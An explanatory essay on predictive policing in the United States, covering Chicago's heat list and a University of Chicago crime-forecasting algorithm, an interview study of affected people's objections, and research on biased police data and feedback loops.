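# What People Affected by Policing Say Against Predictive Policing: Abolitionist, Reformist and Co-option Arguments

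## Predictive policing and the people it affects

Predictive policing is the use of statistical models to forecast where crime will occur, or who will commit it or be its victim, so that police can act beforehand. Police have always made informal forecasts, as when a sergeant who expects trouble on a few blocks on Friday nights sends extra officers there. From around 2009, American departments began using software for part of this judgement. Supporters presented the change as a reform. They argued that forecasts made from data would be more objective than hunches, help departments spread their patrols sensibly, and partly answer complaints about race.

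Many of the people affected do not accept this. Ziosi and Pruss (2024), in *Evidence of What, for Whom?*, interviewed 18 researchers, public officials, police officers and community workers, most of them from the Chicago area. The objections they recorded include claims that the tools are racist, that technology will not fix policing, and that labels such as "evidence-based" and "open source" help to sell software that nobody in the affected neighbourhoods asked for. Judging these objections requires some knowledge of what the tools do and whom they affect.

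### Forecasting places, forecasting people

Place-based tools start from an old observation in criminology, that crime clusters. At a workshop in June 2024, the law professor Andrew Ferguson described an early tool whose designers were inspired by the study of earthquakes. On their theory, some property crimes have aftershocks, so a burglary raises the risk of another one nearby soon after, either because the same group comes back or because neighbouring houses are easy to enter for the same reason. Ferguson explained in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025) that the tool used the type, time and place of past crimes along with calls to the police, but not arrests. It produced a map of 500-by-500-foot boxes where the risk of a particular crime was high.

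If thieves break into three garages on one block in a week, the software's next map marks the box around that block. An officer with no call to answer then drives over and circles for a while or leaves a marked car at the kerb. The software could also log how long officers stayed.

Other early tools added the season, the day of the week, holidays and sporting events. One mapped physical features around which crime tended to cluster, such as petrol stations that stay open late. Such maps can also guide responses other than police patrols. In Newark, New Jersey, residents used one to investigate why gun violence was concentrated around certain corner shops. They interviewed the owners and customers and got better street lighting installed. Some violent crimes then fell, according to an account in the National Academies' *Key Considerations for Predictive Policing Technologies* (2025).

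The choice of data matters. A map made from emergency calls will differ from one made from arrests, because some people call the police more readily than others and officers make arrests where they happen to be. The choice of crime matters too. Developers began with burglary and theft and moved on to robbery, assault and guns. Ferguson knew of no department that had used such a tool to look for fraud or other white-collar crime.

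Person-based tools forecast who will be involved in crime, as a perpetrator or as a victim. The main example here is Chicago's Strategic Subject List, better known as the "heat list", which the Illinois Institute of Technology built for the Chicago police, who started using it in 2012. The police gathered data on everyone they had arrested in the previous four years, according to Filter's *The Lessons of Chicago’s Disastrous “Crime Prediction” Experiment*. From a person's history, the model calculated a risk score, which estimated the chance that the person would become a "party to violence", as either the shooter or the person shot.

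Because one score covered both victims and offenders, a man could move up the list by getting shot. According to a press analysis archived in the AI Incident Database, a man with a score of 460 who was shot in April 2016 would probably have scored only about 20 points higher by July. Police and outreach workers visited some listed people at home to warn them or offer help, a practice the department called "custom notification". The scores also appeared in arrest records, and officers used them to pick people for targeted busts, according to KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims*.

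Elizabeth Joh, a law professor who spoke at the same 2024 workshop as Ferguson, calls this gap between forecast and action the "handoff problem". A model produces a box on a map or a score, but it doesn't specify what an officer should do on arrival. An officer may also keep returning to an area because they remember old forecasts, even when no current forecast points there. American law does little to narrow the gap. To stop someone, an officer needs "reasonable suspicion", a flexible standard that lets police combine many kinds of information, and Joh expects courts to treat a forecast as one more kind.

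### Chicago, 2003 to 2024

Chicago's police adopted CompStat, an early programme for forecasting crime by area, in 2003, nine years before the heat list. One version of the list held 398,684 people, Filter reported, equal to about one in seven of the city's population. Reporters at the *Chicago Sun-Times* obtained a version only after a long legal fight with the department. It included people whom prosecutors had never charged with a violent crime or with illegal gun possession.

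The police stopped using the list in November 2019. Two months later the city's watchdog, the Chicago Office of Inspector General, published *The Chicago Police Department's Former Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The department had worked for ten years on the list and a successor model, which sorted people into risk tiers instead of giving them scores, and had received $3.8 million in federal grants for them. The inspectors complained, among other things, that the scores were unreliable and that officers lacked proper training to use them. The ACLU of Illinois, a civil-liberties group that had long opposed the programme, welcomed its end and said that the people in the databases were disproportionately people of colour.

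By then the city was also using ShotSpotter, which the police had adopted in 2018. The system uses microphones to detect gunfire and software to send officers to the spot. It reports sounds that have already happened rather than forecasting crime, but its effect on a street resembles that of a place-based forecast, because officers arrive expecting danger on the basis of a computer's output rather than a neighbour's call. In March 2021 police killed Adam Toledo, who was 13, in an incident that involved ShotSpotter, and opposition hardened. Investigators concluded that the system was inaccurate, worsened over-policing in neighbourhoods of colour and led to more unconstitutional stops. In February 2024 the city announced that it would drop the contract by September.

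During this period, the courts were pressing for a wider overhaul of the department. A consent decree, which is a reform agreement that a judge can enforce, requires Chicago to change how its police train, use force and answer for misconduct. Ziosi and Pruss date the decree to 2017, but that is when the state of Illinois sued the city; a federal judge approved the decree in 2019. People in the city therefore already had firm opinions about predictive policing when University of Chicago researchers published a new crime-prediction algorithm in 2022. No police department had deployed the algorithm when Ziosi and Pruss wrote.

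### The tools in use in 2026

Many of the first forecasting programmes, in Chicago and elsewhere, have closed or changed, but police still use prediction. Ferguson judged in 2024 that it had become a common part of everyday police systems, where it is harder to identify than a product with its own name and contract.

The clearest case is the real-time crime centre, a room or, increasingly, a website where analysts watch a city through one screen. Hundreds of American departments have one. Axon's Fusus, a leading product, combines feeds from body cameras, dashboard cameras, emergency dispatch, gunshot detectors and street cameras, including those of businesses that opt in. NPR's *Flock is catching flak* (2026) reports that just over 100 agencies used Fusus in 2024 and more than twice as many do now. Officers value its speed, and a sheriff's lieutenant in South Carolina credited it with finding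 a man who had shot a policeman and fled. A police official in Maryland told NPR that people who are "not up to no good" have nothing to worry about, because analysts look only at people who are committing crimes.

Networks of licence-plate cameras are the other large change. Flock, a leading supplier, sells police cameras that record passing cars. University of Michigan STPP (2026), a science and technology policy programme, describes them as "allegedly" able to predict where a driver will go next, and the evidence on that feature is thin. The evidence about the federal Border Patrol is much better. In *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns*, Tau and Burke (2025) found that the agency runs a national plate-reading network in which an algorithm flags cars by their origin, destination and route. Agents then ask local police to find a reason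 to pull the driver over. One camera near the Michigan–Indiana border records traffic heading for Chicago. Some counties reported looking up plates for the agency's parent body even in states, such as Illinois, that ban sharing such data with immigration authorities.

In 2022 Alek Schott, a Houston man, drove to a town near the Mexican border for a business meeting and stayed one night. On his way home, sheriff's deputies held him at the roadside for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing. One deputy said this happens "nine times out of 10". Former federal officials disagree about how well licence-plate patterns work for finding contraband. One put the success rate at 85 per cent, and another, from a different sector, knew of no seizure that had rested on plate patterns alone.

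In September 2026 it emerged that the agency also analyses people's financial activity. Cox (2026), in *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits*, identified Border Patrol units in Washington state and Texas, called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams, that study this and other data and pass names to local police. In May a Montana officer stopped a driver named Kyle Olson, telling him that his number plate was partly obstructed. Olson had cannabis in the car, and prosecutors charged him over it. He learned what had really prompted the stop only from a government document his lawyers received during the case. According to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data*, the agency will not say what financial data it examines or whether it gets warrants for it.

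### Who counts as affected

The phrase "the community" hides how people affected by predictive policing belong to overlapping groups that want different things.

Residents of heavily patrolled areas are the largest group, and most of them have never been on any list. They live with extra stops and often with crime as well. The criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe told the National Academies workshop that more than half of shooting victims in Philadelphia were within two blocks of home, and that over 90 per cent were not white. A resident can reasonably want both fewer shootings and fewer stops. People on a list have a narrower and more personal stake, because their score appears in an arrest record or leads to a home visit, and they may have no way to see or correct it. Drivers such as Schott and Olson are now in the same position, although they may live hundreds of miles from any heavily patrolled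 neighbourhood.

People who have been to prison have a particular reason to fear a tool that uses old records. For someone on parole, a routine stop can put their freedom at risk in a way it does not for a neighbour who isn't. Activists and scholars often use "system-impacted" to describe anyone who has been arrested, prosecuted or imprisoned, and some writers include their families and neighbours. Re-entry groups help people find housing and jobs after prison. Former prisoners run some of these groups, but a group must also consider its funders, staff and caseload, so its position on police software may not match that of each person it helps.

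Campaign groups, by contrast, exist to change or stop a policy. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition analysed whom the Los Angeles police had labelled "chronic offenders" under a programme called Operation LASER. In Ramsey County, Minnesota, parents and local organisations formed a coalition in 2018 against a plan to pool school and county data and score children for their risk of future trouble with the law. The county dropped the plan the next year, according to Inquest's *Carceral AI is here. It’s time to fight back*, an essay that grew out of a report by researchers and activists, including Pruss. Such wins take organisation and time, which many listed people do not have, and they make campaigners the voices that outsiders hear most.

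### Reform and abolition

Affected people also disagree about what should replace the tools. Some of the terms for this disagreement date from the 1960s, when the French social theorist André Gorz, writing about labour movements, distinguished two kinds of reform. A *reformist reform* limits its aims to what the present system can accommodate, such as adjusting a forecasting tool so that it spreads patrols more evenly between rich and poor districts. A *non-reformist reform* starts from what people need and is meant to shrink or replace the present system over time. For example, a city might cancel the forecasting contract, hire no officers with the savings, and pay for housing and jobs for people leaving prison. Many who favour the second kind are working towards *abolition*, which means ending reliance on police and prisons and keeping people safe in other ways. In practice, a neighbourhood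 might have trained local mediators who step into disputes before anyone fires a gun, and need no police patrols.

The categories are easier to define than to apply, because the same act can be either kind of reform depending on what follows it. Chicago's decision to drop ShotSpotter, for example, is a reformist reform if the police spend the money on a better gunshot detector, but it is what Gorz called a non-reformist reform if the money goes to the neighborhoods that had the microphones and the police budget shrinks by the same amount.

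## One Chicago study, many readings of the same bias

People who agree that policing is biased can still draw opposite conclusions. In 2022 Victor Rotaru, Ishanu Chattopadhyay and three colleagues at the University of Chicago published the crime-forecasting algorithm mentioned above and reported that Chicago's police responded to crime differently in rich and poor areas. Ziosi and Pruss asked people in and around the city's criminal legal system what they made of that finding. Some wanted more officers in poor neighbourhoods, others wanted nobody to use the tool, and a few wanted to collect data on the police instead.

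### How the forecast works

The developers used the city's public log of reported crimes, which lists the type, time and place of each incident. They kept violent crime (homicide, assault and battery) and property crime (burglary, theft and car theft), but not drug offences. Then they divided Chicago into squares about 1,000 feet across and recorded whether each square had at least one crime of each kind on a given day.

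Unlike the aftershock tools, this one tests every pair of squares, however far apart, to see whether crime in one helps predict crime in the other some days later. Suppose thefts in one square tend to come ten days before thefts in a square four miles away. The software builds a small estimator for that link and keeps it if it predicts thefts in the second square better than that square's own past does. The developers call the result a "Granger network", after the economist Clive Granger, who devised this kind of test. A link is a useful correlation, not necessarily a cause. With more than 2,000 squares and delays of up to 60 days, there were up to 2.6 billion possible links. The software weights the useful links and combines them into a risk score for each square, about a week ahead.

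The developers trained the model on three years of records and tested it on the following year. *Algorithm predicts crime a week in advance*, a University of Chicago news release, gives its accuracy as about 90 per cent. The developers' main measure, which came to about 90 per cent, was the chance that the model scored a square with a crime higher than a square without one, not the share of forecasts that came true. By the developers' figures, when the model forecast a violent crime in a Chicago square, one followed at best 46 per cent of the time, and for property crime the figure was 43 per cent. More than half of these forecasts were therefore wrong, but the model still did better than guessing, since fewer than one square in ten had a violent crime on a typical day.

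### What the arrests showed

The developers modelled crime and arrests separately, so they could compare crime with the police response to it. When they raised the crime rate in their simulation by 10 per cent, forecast arrests for the following week rose by about 15 per cent in the best-off quarter of the city and fell by more than 30 per cent in the rest. The developers' explanation is that police have limited staff and prioritise wealthy areas, so a rise in crime draws officers away from poorer ones.

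The developers also checked the records directly, because a simulation can only suggest this. Crime in Chicago rises between February and the summer, by roughly the same proportion in rich and poor areas. From 2014 to 2017, arrests per crime rose over those months in the richer areas and fell in the others. This is better evidence than the simulation, but the developers had no data on where officers were. Fewer arrests could mean fewer patrols, or that detectives gave up sooner or witnesses were less willing to talk. For the seven other cities in the study, they had no arrest data and inferred a similar bias from a simulated fall in reported crime, so the finding about arrests applies only to Chicago.

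Their remedy was to allocate police according to need, with less regard to neighbourhood wealth, and to use the tool to check progress. But poorer areas have more reported crime, so measuring need by crime counts will send more police there. The developers warned that people might misread their results as a case for heavier enforcement in Black and Latino neighbourhoods, but they did not explain how allocating patrols by need would prevent that. Papachristos (2022), in *The promises and perils of crime prediction*, a commentary in the same journal, accepted that the tool forecast crime more accurately but warned that misuse of such findings could do more harm than good.

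### Has anyone deployed it?

In July 2022, Chattopadhyay said the algorithm was "pretty complete" and that some police deployments might come within a year (Wray, 2022, *Algorithm reignites debate on crime prediction*). As of December 2026, there is no public report of one.

A police department or software company would not need his help to use the code. The team released it in November 2021 as zeroknowledgediscovery's *Cynet* (2021). The software directory Ecosyste.ms lists it, in the entry *cynet*, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse the code and sell products made from it. Cost is a bigger obstacle. Chattopadhyay told Wray that anyone with a "moderately powerful" computing setup could reproduce the results, but fitting the Chicago model took about 200,000 core-hours, or roughly ten months of non-stop work for one 28-core machine. One police officer in the interview study wanted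 the tool and wondered whether he would have to ask foundations for the money.

The University of South Florida has also put a forecasting tool into use. It announced a pilot with the police in Sarasota, whose chief and deputy chief were to use the forecasts when deciding where to send officers. The university later reported that the tool was "associated with" a drop in crime of nearly 20 per cent, which doesn't establish how much of the drop the tool caused.

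### Eighteen interviews

Ziosi and Pruss approached 62 people, and 18 agreed to be interviewed. Seven came from community organisations, with four from re-entry associations and three from groups working on safety. Six were researchers, one of whom had helped to build the algorithm. The other five were from the public sector: two police officers, a county commissioner, a contractor and someone from an oversight body. Ziosi conducted all the interviews, most of them by video call, and they lasted 39 minutes on average. She asked people what algorithmic bias and enforcement bias meant to them, why they thought these existed and what an ideal solution would look like.

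The study's table lists only two of the 18 participants as system-impacted, although seven more worked directly with people who were. All the community participants came through organisations, so the sample leaves out residents of heavily patrolled streets who belong to no group. The authors found some participants through their own research and the rest through referrals, a method that reaches people who know each other. Eight participants knew the algorithm directly. Several others had never heard of it, and their remarks are about policing in Chicago or predictive tools in general.

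A sample like this can show what positions exist and how the people who hold them reason, but not how common any position is among Chicagoans, or even among re-entry workers. The researchers deliberately sought variety, and they stopped recruiting when nothing new was coming up or when they ran out of time. They also report that people in positions of power tended to be more optimistic about AI. This is only a reasonable hypothesis, since the study included two police officers and they disagreed about predictive policing.

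### Six uses of one finding

The study sorts participants' responses into six uses of the evidence, adapting a scheme that the scholar Catherine D'Ignazio developed from her study of activists who document killings of women. The categories describe uses rather than people, and several participants appear in more than one.

Researchers and officials mostly wanted to *reform* the police. Three of the researchers, including the developer, treated the bias as a problem of officers being in the wrong places, which the city should fix by moving them. One of the three said that "police presence alone deters crime", even when officers arrest nobody. The county commissioner was more concerned with prejudice among officers and judges, and favoured training against it. These remedies are separate, since neither would fix the problem the other addresses. Neither group was united in supporting the software.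 The developer did not want police to use it directly to allocate patrols, and the officer who most valued a visible police presence worried that forecasting would keep colleagues at their desks.

The second officer used the evidence to *reaffirm* what the police already do. He said that almost all the victims in high-crime areas, and almost everyone committing the crimes, were Black or Brown. "We're there because the data says that's where we need to be," he said. He argued that the police cannot be biased in a patrol area where everyone is the same race. But the developers compared the police response in different areas, and an area whose residents are all of one race can still get a worse response than the area next to it. He also hoped to "break down the cycles", by which he meant sending more police to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Most of the evidence for this category comes from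 his interview, so it shows how an officer can take in evidence of bias without changing his mind, but not how many officers do.

The strongest call to reject the tool came from the system-impacted head of a re-entry organisation, who said, "I don't think it should be used in any way, shape or form." This person argued that the tool could not be neutral and would harm people of the speaker's own race. Others had practical objections. The senior academic who supported more patrols in poor areas thought an algorithm was an inefficient way to learn that police neglect those areas, and admitted to barely understanding the method despite holding a PhD. A re-entry worker said that nobody needs an algorithm to know that people leaving prison face housing and job discrimination, which pushes them back towards crime.

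The developer's account of why the team chose crime gives some support to people who say that no one in these neighbourhoods asked for the tool. The researchers had a general method and wanted a hard problem with plenty of data to try it on. In the developer's words, "Why crime? No particular reason." *Long-range Event-level Prediction and Response Simulation for Urban Crime and Global Terrorism* (2019), a preprint, uses the same kind of network for both crime and terrorism. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the military, paid for part of the Chicago work. This history doesn't make the forecasts wrong, and a tool can be useful to people who never asked for it. But it does explain why people could still argue about the tool's purpose after the team had published it.

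Some researchers and organisers wanted to reveal what the police do. One, who worked with grassroots groups that watch officers and courts, wanted "data that helps us understand how the police see our communities". Another research group in Chicago trained a simple classifier on complaints about the police to group them by what families said had happened to them, rather than by official categories such as "operation and personnel violation".

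This comes close to what the developers hoped for. *Watching the Watchers*, an essay by one of them, argues that AI can be used to "audit the state". But the developers audit the police with crime and arrest records that the police produced, and an audit of those records cannot find misconduct that officers never wrote down. The groups in the interviews distrust the records, so they gather counterdata.

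Community workers also tried to *reframe* crime as a result of poverty and segregation. One called it a delusion that "we can scare people out of crimes of poverty". Another compared the criminal legal system to a hospital with only an emergency room. On this view, the developers found a real disparity but defined the problem too narrowly. People in poor areas of Chicago have less wealth and live shorter lives, and police there make fewer arrests per crime. A better patrol schedule would change only the arrest rate.

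The remaining use was to *repair* families and neighbourhoods. An organiser from a re-entry group wanted to ask "how this information helps us build healthy communities" instead of how it reduces crime. People who shared this goal had different plans. Some wanted the state to clear criminal records after a number of years, and others put police accountability first. The contractor recognised that the causes were structural but proposed helping individuals move away, or reclaiming dangerous places with barbecues and sports competitions. A member of a community group wanted to work on wealth and health.

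Most of the differences among the six uses come from beliefs about what causes the disparity, which might be a bad patrol schedule, prejudiced officers, or the city's history of segregation, and about whether more police make a poor neighbourhood safer. The senior academic and the officer who wanted the tool both said that residents ask for more police because they need them. A community worker had heard the same request from older Black residents, but said "it's the only tool they know". Evidence about patrols and crime could settle part of this dispute, but not the question of what those residents would ask for if the city offered them something else.

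### Two meanings of "overpoliced"

Much of the disagreement is over the word "overpoliced", whose meaning, according to Ziosi and Pruss, changes with the wealth of the neighbourhood. They read the developers' paper as describing wealthy areas that have more police because they have more resources. Being overpoliced in this sense is a privilege, since a burglary there is more likely to end in an arrest. Interviewees from community groups and the public sector used the word for poorer areas with more crime. One organiser said that police in such areas are there to enforce the law, not to deter crime, which for residents means more stops and more suspicion.

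The contrast is a fair account of what the finding implies, but it is unfair to the developers' wording, because they used "over-policing" to mean roughly what the community groups meant by it. Their paper warned against concluding that there is "too much" policing in low-crime, mostly white areas. Chattopadhyay told Wray that over-policing poor communities would make their crime rates look higher than they are, and that the algorithm could not detect this. *Watching the Watchers* also accepted as legitimate poorer communities' complaint that they are "over-policed and under-protected".

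Both descriptions can be true of the same street because they concern different police work. The developers counted arrests for burglary, assault and other serious crimes. They left out drug offences, traffic stops and minor infractions, where they expected police discretion to distort the records most. So a woman on a poor block might report a break-in and never hear of an arrest, while officers stop her son twice in the same month. The model's data would show the missing arrest but not the stops. In the interview, the senior academic described such communities as "both over- and under-policed at the same time".

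Extra officers sent under the patrol reform might make more burglary arrests, but they might also make more stops. If the police then used the tool to measure progress towards fairness, as the developers suggested, they would count the arrests as an improvement and leave out the stops.

### Names for the objections

Ziosi and Pruss coded the interview transcripts by attaching short labels to passages and grouping the labels into seven themes. They worded the labels themselves rather than quoting the interviewees. Four of the labels describe objections that recur throughout the dispute about predictive policing.

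The most common theme, "Downsides of AI", includes both "AI is racist/not objective" and "Technology isn't going to fix policing", but these are different claims. People who make the first say that the tool's results are biased, often because police records are. Someone who makes the second could oppose the tool even if its forecasts were perfectly accurate, because they think the problems with policing lie elsewhere.

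The theme "Co-option and exploitation" includes the labels "Co-opting evidence-based label" and "Open source as a marketing strategy", along with commercial interest in predicting crime and the exploitation of communities by academics. The evidence for the two labels is uneven. On open source, the paper quotes the officer who wanted the tool, who welcomed its open code as an answer to the "buzzwords" of transparency and accountability. A re-entry organiser replied that releasing code gives developers more responsibility for how others use it. The paper quotes no participant who explicitly complains about the phrase "evidence-based", and its table gives no counts for individual labels, so it doesn't show how many people raised the point.

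Some of the listed upsides are nearly the opposite of the objections. They include the view that an algorithm "can be more objective" than biased humans, and "Open source" appears again, this time as a benefit. A re-entry worker and a police officer may both be thinking of the public code but disagree entirely about whom it serves.

### The authors' own position

Ziosi and Pruss write that they "do not support the development" of this tool or similar ones in any form. They describe themselves as white women academics with no personal contact with the American criminal legal system, and say this affected what participants were willing to tell them. They did not pay the participants, one of whom objected to academics who take people's stories and never come back.

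The researchers go beyond the interviews when they argue that a response to bias centred on affected communities would leave no room for crime prediction tools. They rely on standpoint theory, which holds that people at the margins of society are better placed than people with power to notice its injustices. The theory gives them a reason to weigh the former prisoner's view more heavily than the officer's. But the community participants did not all agree. One re-entry organiser wanted residents to be active creators of the algorithms that police use in their neighbourhoods, which is a demand for control over the tools rather than a ban. A reader could accept standpoint theory and every interview in the study and still think that residents should decide for themselves whether police use these tools.

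The paper is also critical of the people whose side it takes. It describes outright opposition to AI, on the grounds that AI is racist and fundamentally flawed, as one of two "AI hype" narratives. The other is the officer's faith in better software. The paper notes that research on earlier data-driven reforms often finds small effects that fade with time. If the same is true of crime forecasting, a city that buys such a tool may mainly lose the money, and people who oppose it because they expect a surge of new arrests would be doing so for the wrong reason.

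## "The algorithm is racist": the argument against objectivity

The system-impacted head of a re-entry organisation told Ziosi and Pruss that nobody should use Chicago's algorithm because "it's just racist and it needs to be stopped". Software companies reply that their tools are objective. PredPol, the Californian company behind the best-known aftershock tool, said that leaving race out of its data "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations". Whether that is a good reply depends on what the critic means by "racist".

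### Three meanings of "racist"

There is little public evidence that the people who build or buy the tools want to harm Black and Latino people, which is one thing a critic may mean by calling the algorithm racist. The most awkward facts for PredPol come from The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021). It reports that the company's co-founders calculated in 2018 that the software would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents one and a half to two and a half times as much. The researchers also devised a version that spread patrols more evenly but was less accurate. The company did not adopt it, and did not send the study to its police customers. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, said the change would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods". So the company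 knew of a racial disparity and accepted it, which is different from wanting one.

Other critics who call the algorithm racist mean that the tools burden some racial groups more than others, whatever anyone intended. Researchers can check this by counting forecasts. But an unequal count doesn't show that the forecasts are wrong, because crime may not be spread evenly either.

The head of the re-entry organisation seems to have meant that the racism is institutional, arguing that people in power like these systems because "it keeps the status quo in place". On this view, the tool is racist even if nobody at the software company is prejudiced, because it turns a racist institution's past decisions into instructions for future patrols. Another re-entry worker doubted that hiring Black or Brown developers would help unless they had studied how systems of bias work.

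Written out, the institutional argument has five premises:

1. Police records measure what the police do as well as what offenders do.
2. What the police do differs by race and neighbourhood.
3. A model trained on the records reproduces those differences.
4. Officers who follow the forecasts create more records of the same kind.
5. People with interests of their own decide what the forecasts mean.

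Someone who accepts all five claims has good reason to deny that a forecast is a neutral measurement of crime, even if the software calculates correctly. Some of the claims have much better evidence than others.

### What police records measure

Few people dispute that the records are incomplete. According to federal figures that The Markup cites, American victims reported 40 per cent of violent crimes and less than a third of property crimes to the police in 2020. Officers then decide what to write down. The Los Angeles police recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012. In New York, more than a hundred retired senior officers told researchers that pressure to show falling crime had led some commanders to manipulate the figures. Some commanders went to crime scenes to talk victims out of filing complaints, and other officers planted drugs on innocent people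 to meet arrest quotas.

These examples come from *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019), a law review article that gave the argument its best-known phrase. In computing, "dirty data" means missing, wrong or inconsistent entries. The article extends the term to any record produced by corrupt, biased or unlawful policing, including arrests of people whom officers had framed. It identifies 13 places where a police department had developed or used predictive tools while government investigators or courts were dealing with its misconduct. In nine of them, data from the unlawful period was available to the forecasting system.

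Chicago was their clearest case. Its police tortured more than a hundred Black men between 1972 and 1991, and a 2015 study by the ACLU of Illinois concluded that many of the department's street stops were unlawful and that Black residents were stopped disproportionately. The researchers found strong evidence that the city's person-based system had used data from such policing. They thought this was extremely likely in New Orleans too, but secrecy prevented them from confirming it. In Maricopa County, Arizona, they found only a high risk of it.

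This is good evidence that racially uneven policing gets into the records, but weaker evidence that it affected any particular forecast. Vendors did not necessarily use all the data available to them. For instance, nobody has shown that the 14,000 misfiled assaults reached PredPol, which began working with the Los Angeles police in that period. Bad records can also make a forecast too low as well as too high. Planted drugs add a crime to a neighbourhood's record, but when a commander talks a victim out of complaining, a crime goes unrecorded and the software will assign fewer officers than the neighbourhood needs. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, though they regard over-policing as the far more serious civil rights problem.

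### Drug crime in Oakland

Most offences have no independent count to compare with the police record, so nobody can say how inaccurate the record is in a given neighbourhood. Drug use is a partial exception because public-health surveys ask people about it. Kristian Lum and William Isaac used such surveys in *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), the study that did most to make "feedback loop" a familiar objection to predictive policing.

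They began with an artificial population that matched the make-up of Oakland, California, and used a national drug survey to estimate how many people in each square of the city used illegal drugs. The estimates were fairly even across the city, but the police's drug records for 2010 clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two largely non-white, low-income areas with about 200 times as many drug arrests as the places outside them.

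Next, Lum and Isaac fed the police records into PredPol's published algorithm and counted how often it would have flagged each square during 2011. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. Finally, they assumed that officers sent to a flagged square would find 20 per cent more crime there, and added these extra crimes to the data. The gap between the algorithm's forecasts for the flagged squares and for the rest of the city grew day by day.

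Lum answered common objections in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), published by HRDAG, the human rights research group where she worked. One was that PredPol trains on crime reports, not arrests. Lum replied that the Oakland data also included incidents that led to no arrest. Another was that people do not always take drugs where they live, so counting users by home address gives a poor baseline. She replied that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents were for possession, which is a reasonable defence of a rough estimate. PredPol itself objected that it did not forecast drug crime. Lum had chosen drugs because a survey of drug use existed, and said her point applied to any model trained on uneven records. The Markup later found four police agencies that had used PredPol to forecast drug crime, against the company's advice.

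For drug offences in Oakland, the study supports the claims that the records were racially uneven and that the model reproduced that unevenness. It provides much less evidence about burglary or car theft. The loop in the last step also depends on the 20 per cent figure, which was assumed, and no police patrols were based on these forecasts.

### Two districts and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies the loop with a model simple enough to solve on paper. An urn contains 60 red balls, each representing a recorded crime in district A, and 40 black balls, each representing a recorded crime in district B. Every morning someone draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the city's only patrol officer to the matching district. If the officer sees a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. Crimes in the other district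 go unrecorded that day.

Suppose the two districts really have the same amount of crime, and the 60–40 split is left over from old patrol habits. The officer goes to A on 60 per cent of days and is equally likely to see a crime in either place, so the next ball to go in has a 60 per cent chance of being red. A's share of the records will then be either 61 out of 101 or 60 out of 101. Its expected share is

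(0.6 × 61 + 0.4 × 60) ÷ 101 = 60.6 ÷ 101 = 0.6.

The same calculation applies at every later step, so the expected share stays at 60 per cent. Any single run of the model will vary before it settles, usually between 50 and 70 per cent. The bias stays the same size on average, although people often say that feedback loops make bias grow. The harm is that the police never find out about it. An officer who chose a district each morning by tossing a coin would eventually learn that the two districts were equal.

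Suppose that a visit to A has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime and a visit to B has an 11 per cent chance. A fair division would give B about 52 per cent of the patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share will instead approach 100 per cent, whatever the urn contained at the start. Each visit to B adds slightly more to the records on average than a visit to A, and the extra records lead to more visits to B, so its share keeps growing.

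The proof is about the very long run, though. If B starts with 40 balls to A's 60, it takes nearly 7,000 new records in a typical run for B to draw level, and for B to reach 90 per cent would take more records than any police force will ever keep. The shift is faster if the areas differ more in crime or if the software drops old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, with each record having a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each day. The busier area should have received 57 per cent of the patrols, but within 1,000 days it was getting nearly all of them. They also showed that the police could prevent this by discarding some of the records from the places they patrol most.

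The urn model doesn't include race. It supports the charge of racism only where the district that starts ahead, or has slightly more recorded crime, is Black or Latino. That is a fair assumption in much of the United States, but it isn't always true. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore. When PredPol's method was trained on all the city's crime records from 2018 and 2019, the feedback loop drifted towards white neighbourhoods. The study also found feedback loops in ordinary hot-spot policing, in which analysts use simple statistics to send officers where past crime has been highest. Over the 300 days, the predictive software was fairer and more accurate than hot-spot policing, but its bias grew faster, so the comparison might reverse over a longer period.

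### When victims supply the records

In the urn, only the officer can add a ball, but most real crime records start with someone else. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims or witnesses account for about 80 per cent of reported crimes and police on the scene for about 6 per cent. MacDonald centred PredPol's defence on this, arguing that people whose cars disappear usually call the police and that the software uses those calls. The philosopher Duncan Purves points out in *Fairness in Algorithmic Policing* that someone who finds their car gone doesn't know who took it, so the thief's race cannot have influenced the decision to report it.

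In the urn model, if residents' reports count as much as the officer's discoveries and residents of both districts report crime at its true rate, a 60–40 start now drifts back to 50–50 when crime is equal. If the chance of crime is 11 per cent in B and 10 per cent in the other district, B ends up with about 54 per cent of the patrols when it should have 52. This is a much smaller problem than patrols never leaving B. But Ensign and colleagues stress that some distortion remains, and in their simulations PredPol's own algorithm seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many residents' reports in the data.

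But residents do not all report crime at the same rate. If crime is equal and people in A are twice as likely to call the police, the urn model ends up sending two-thirds of patrols to A, even if no officer is biased. Semsar and colleagues describe a 2021 study of Bogotá in which Nil-Jana Akpinar, Maria De-Arteaga and Alexandra Chouldechova generated artificial crimes across the city, then deleted some to match how often victims in each district went to the police. Both forecasting models they used predicted too few hotspots in districts with low reporting for the amount of crime there. The study did not include patrols, so feedback could not have caused the error.

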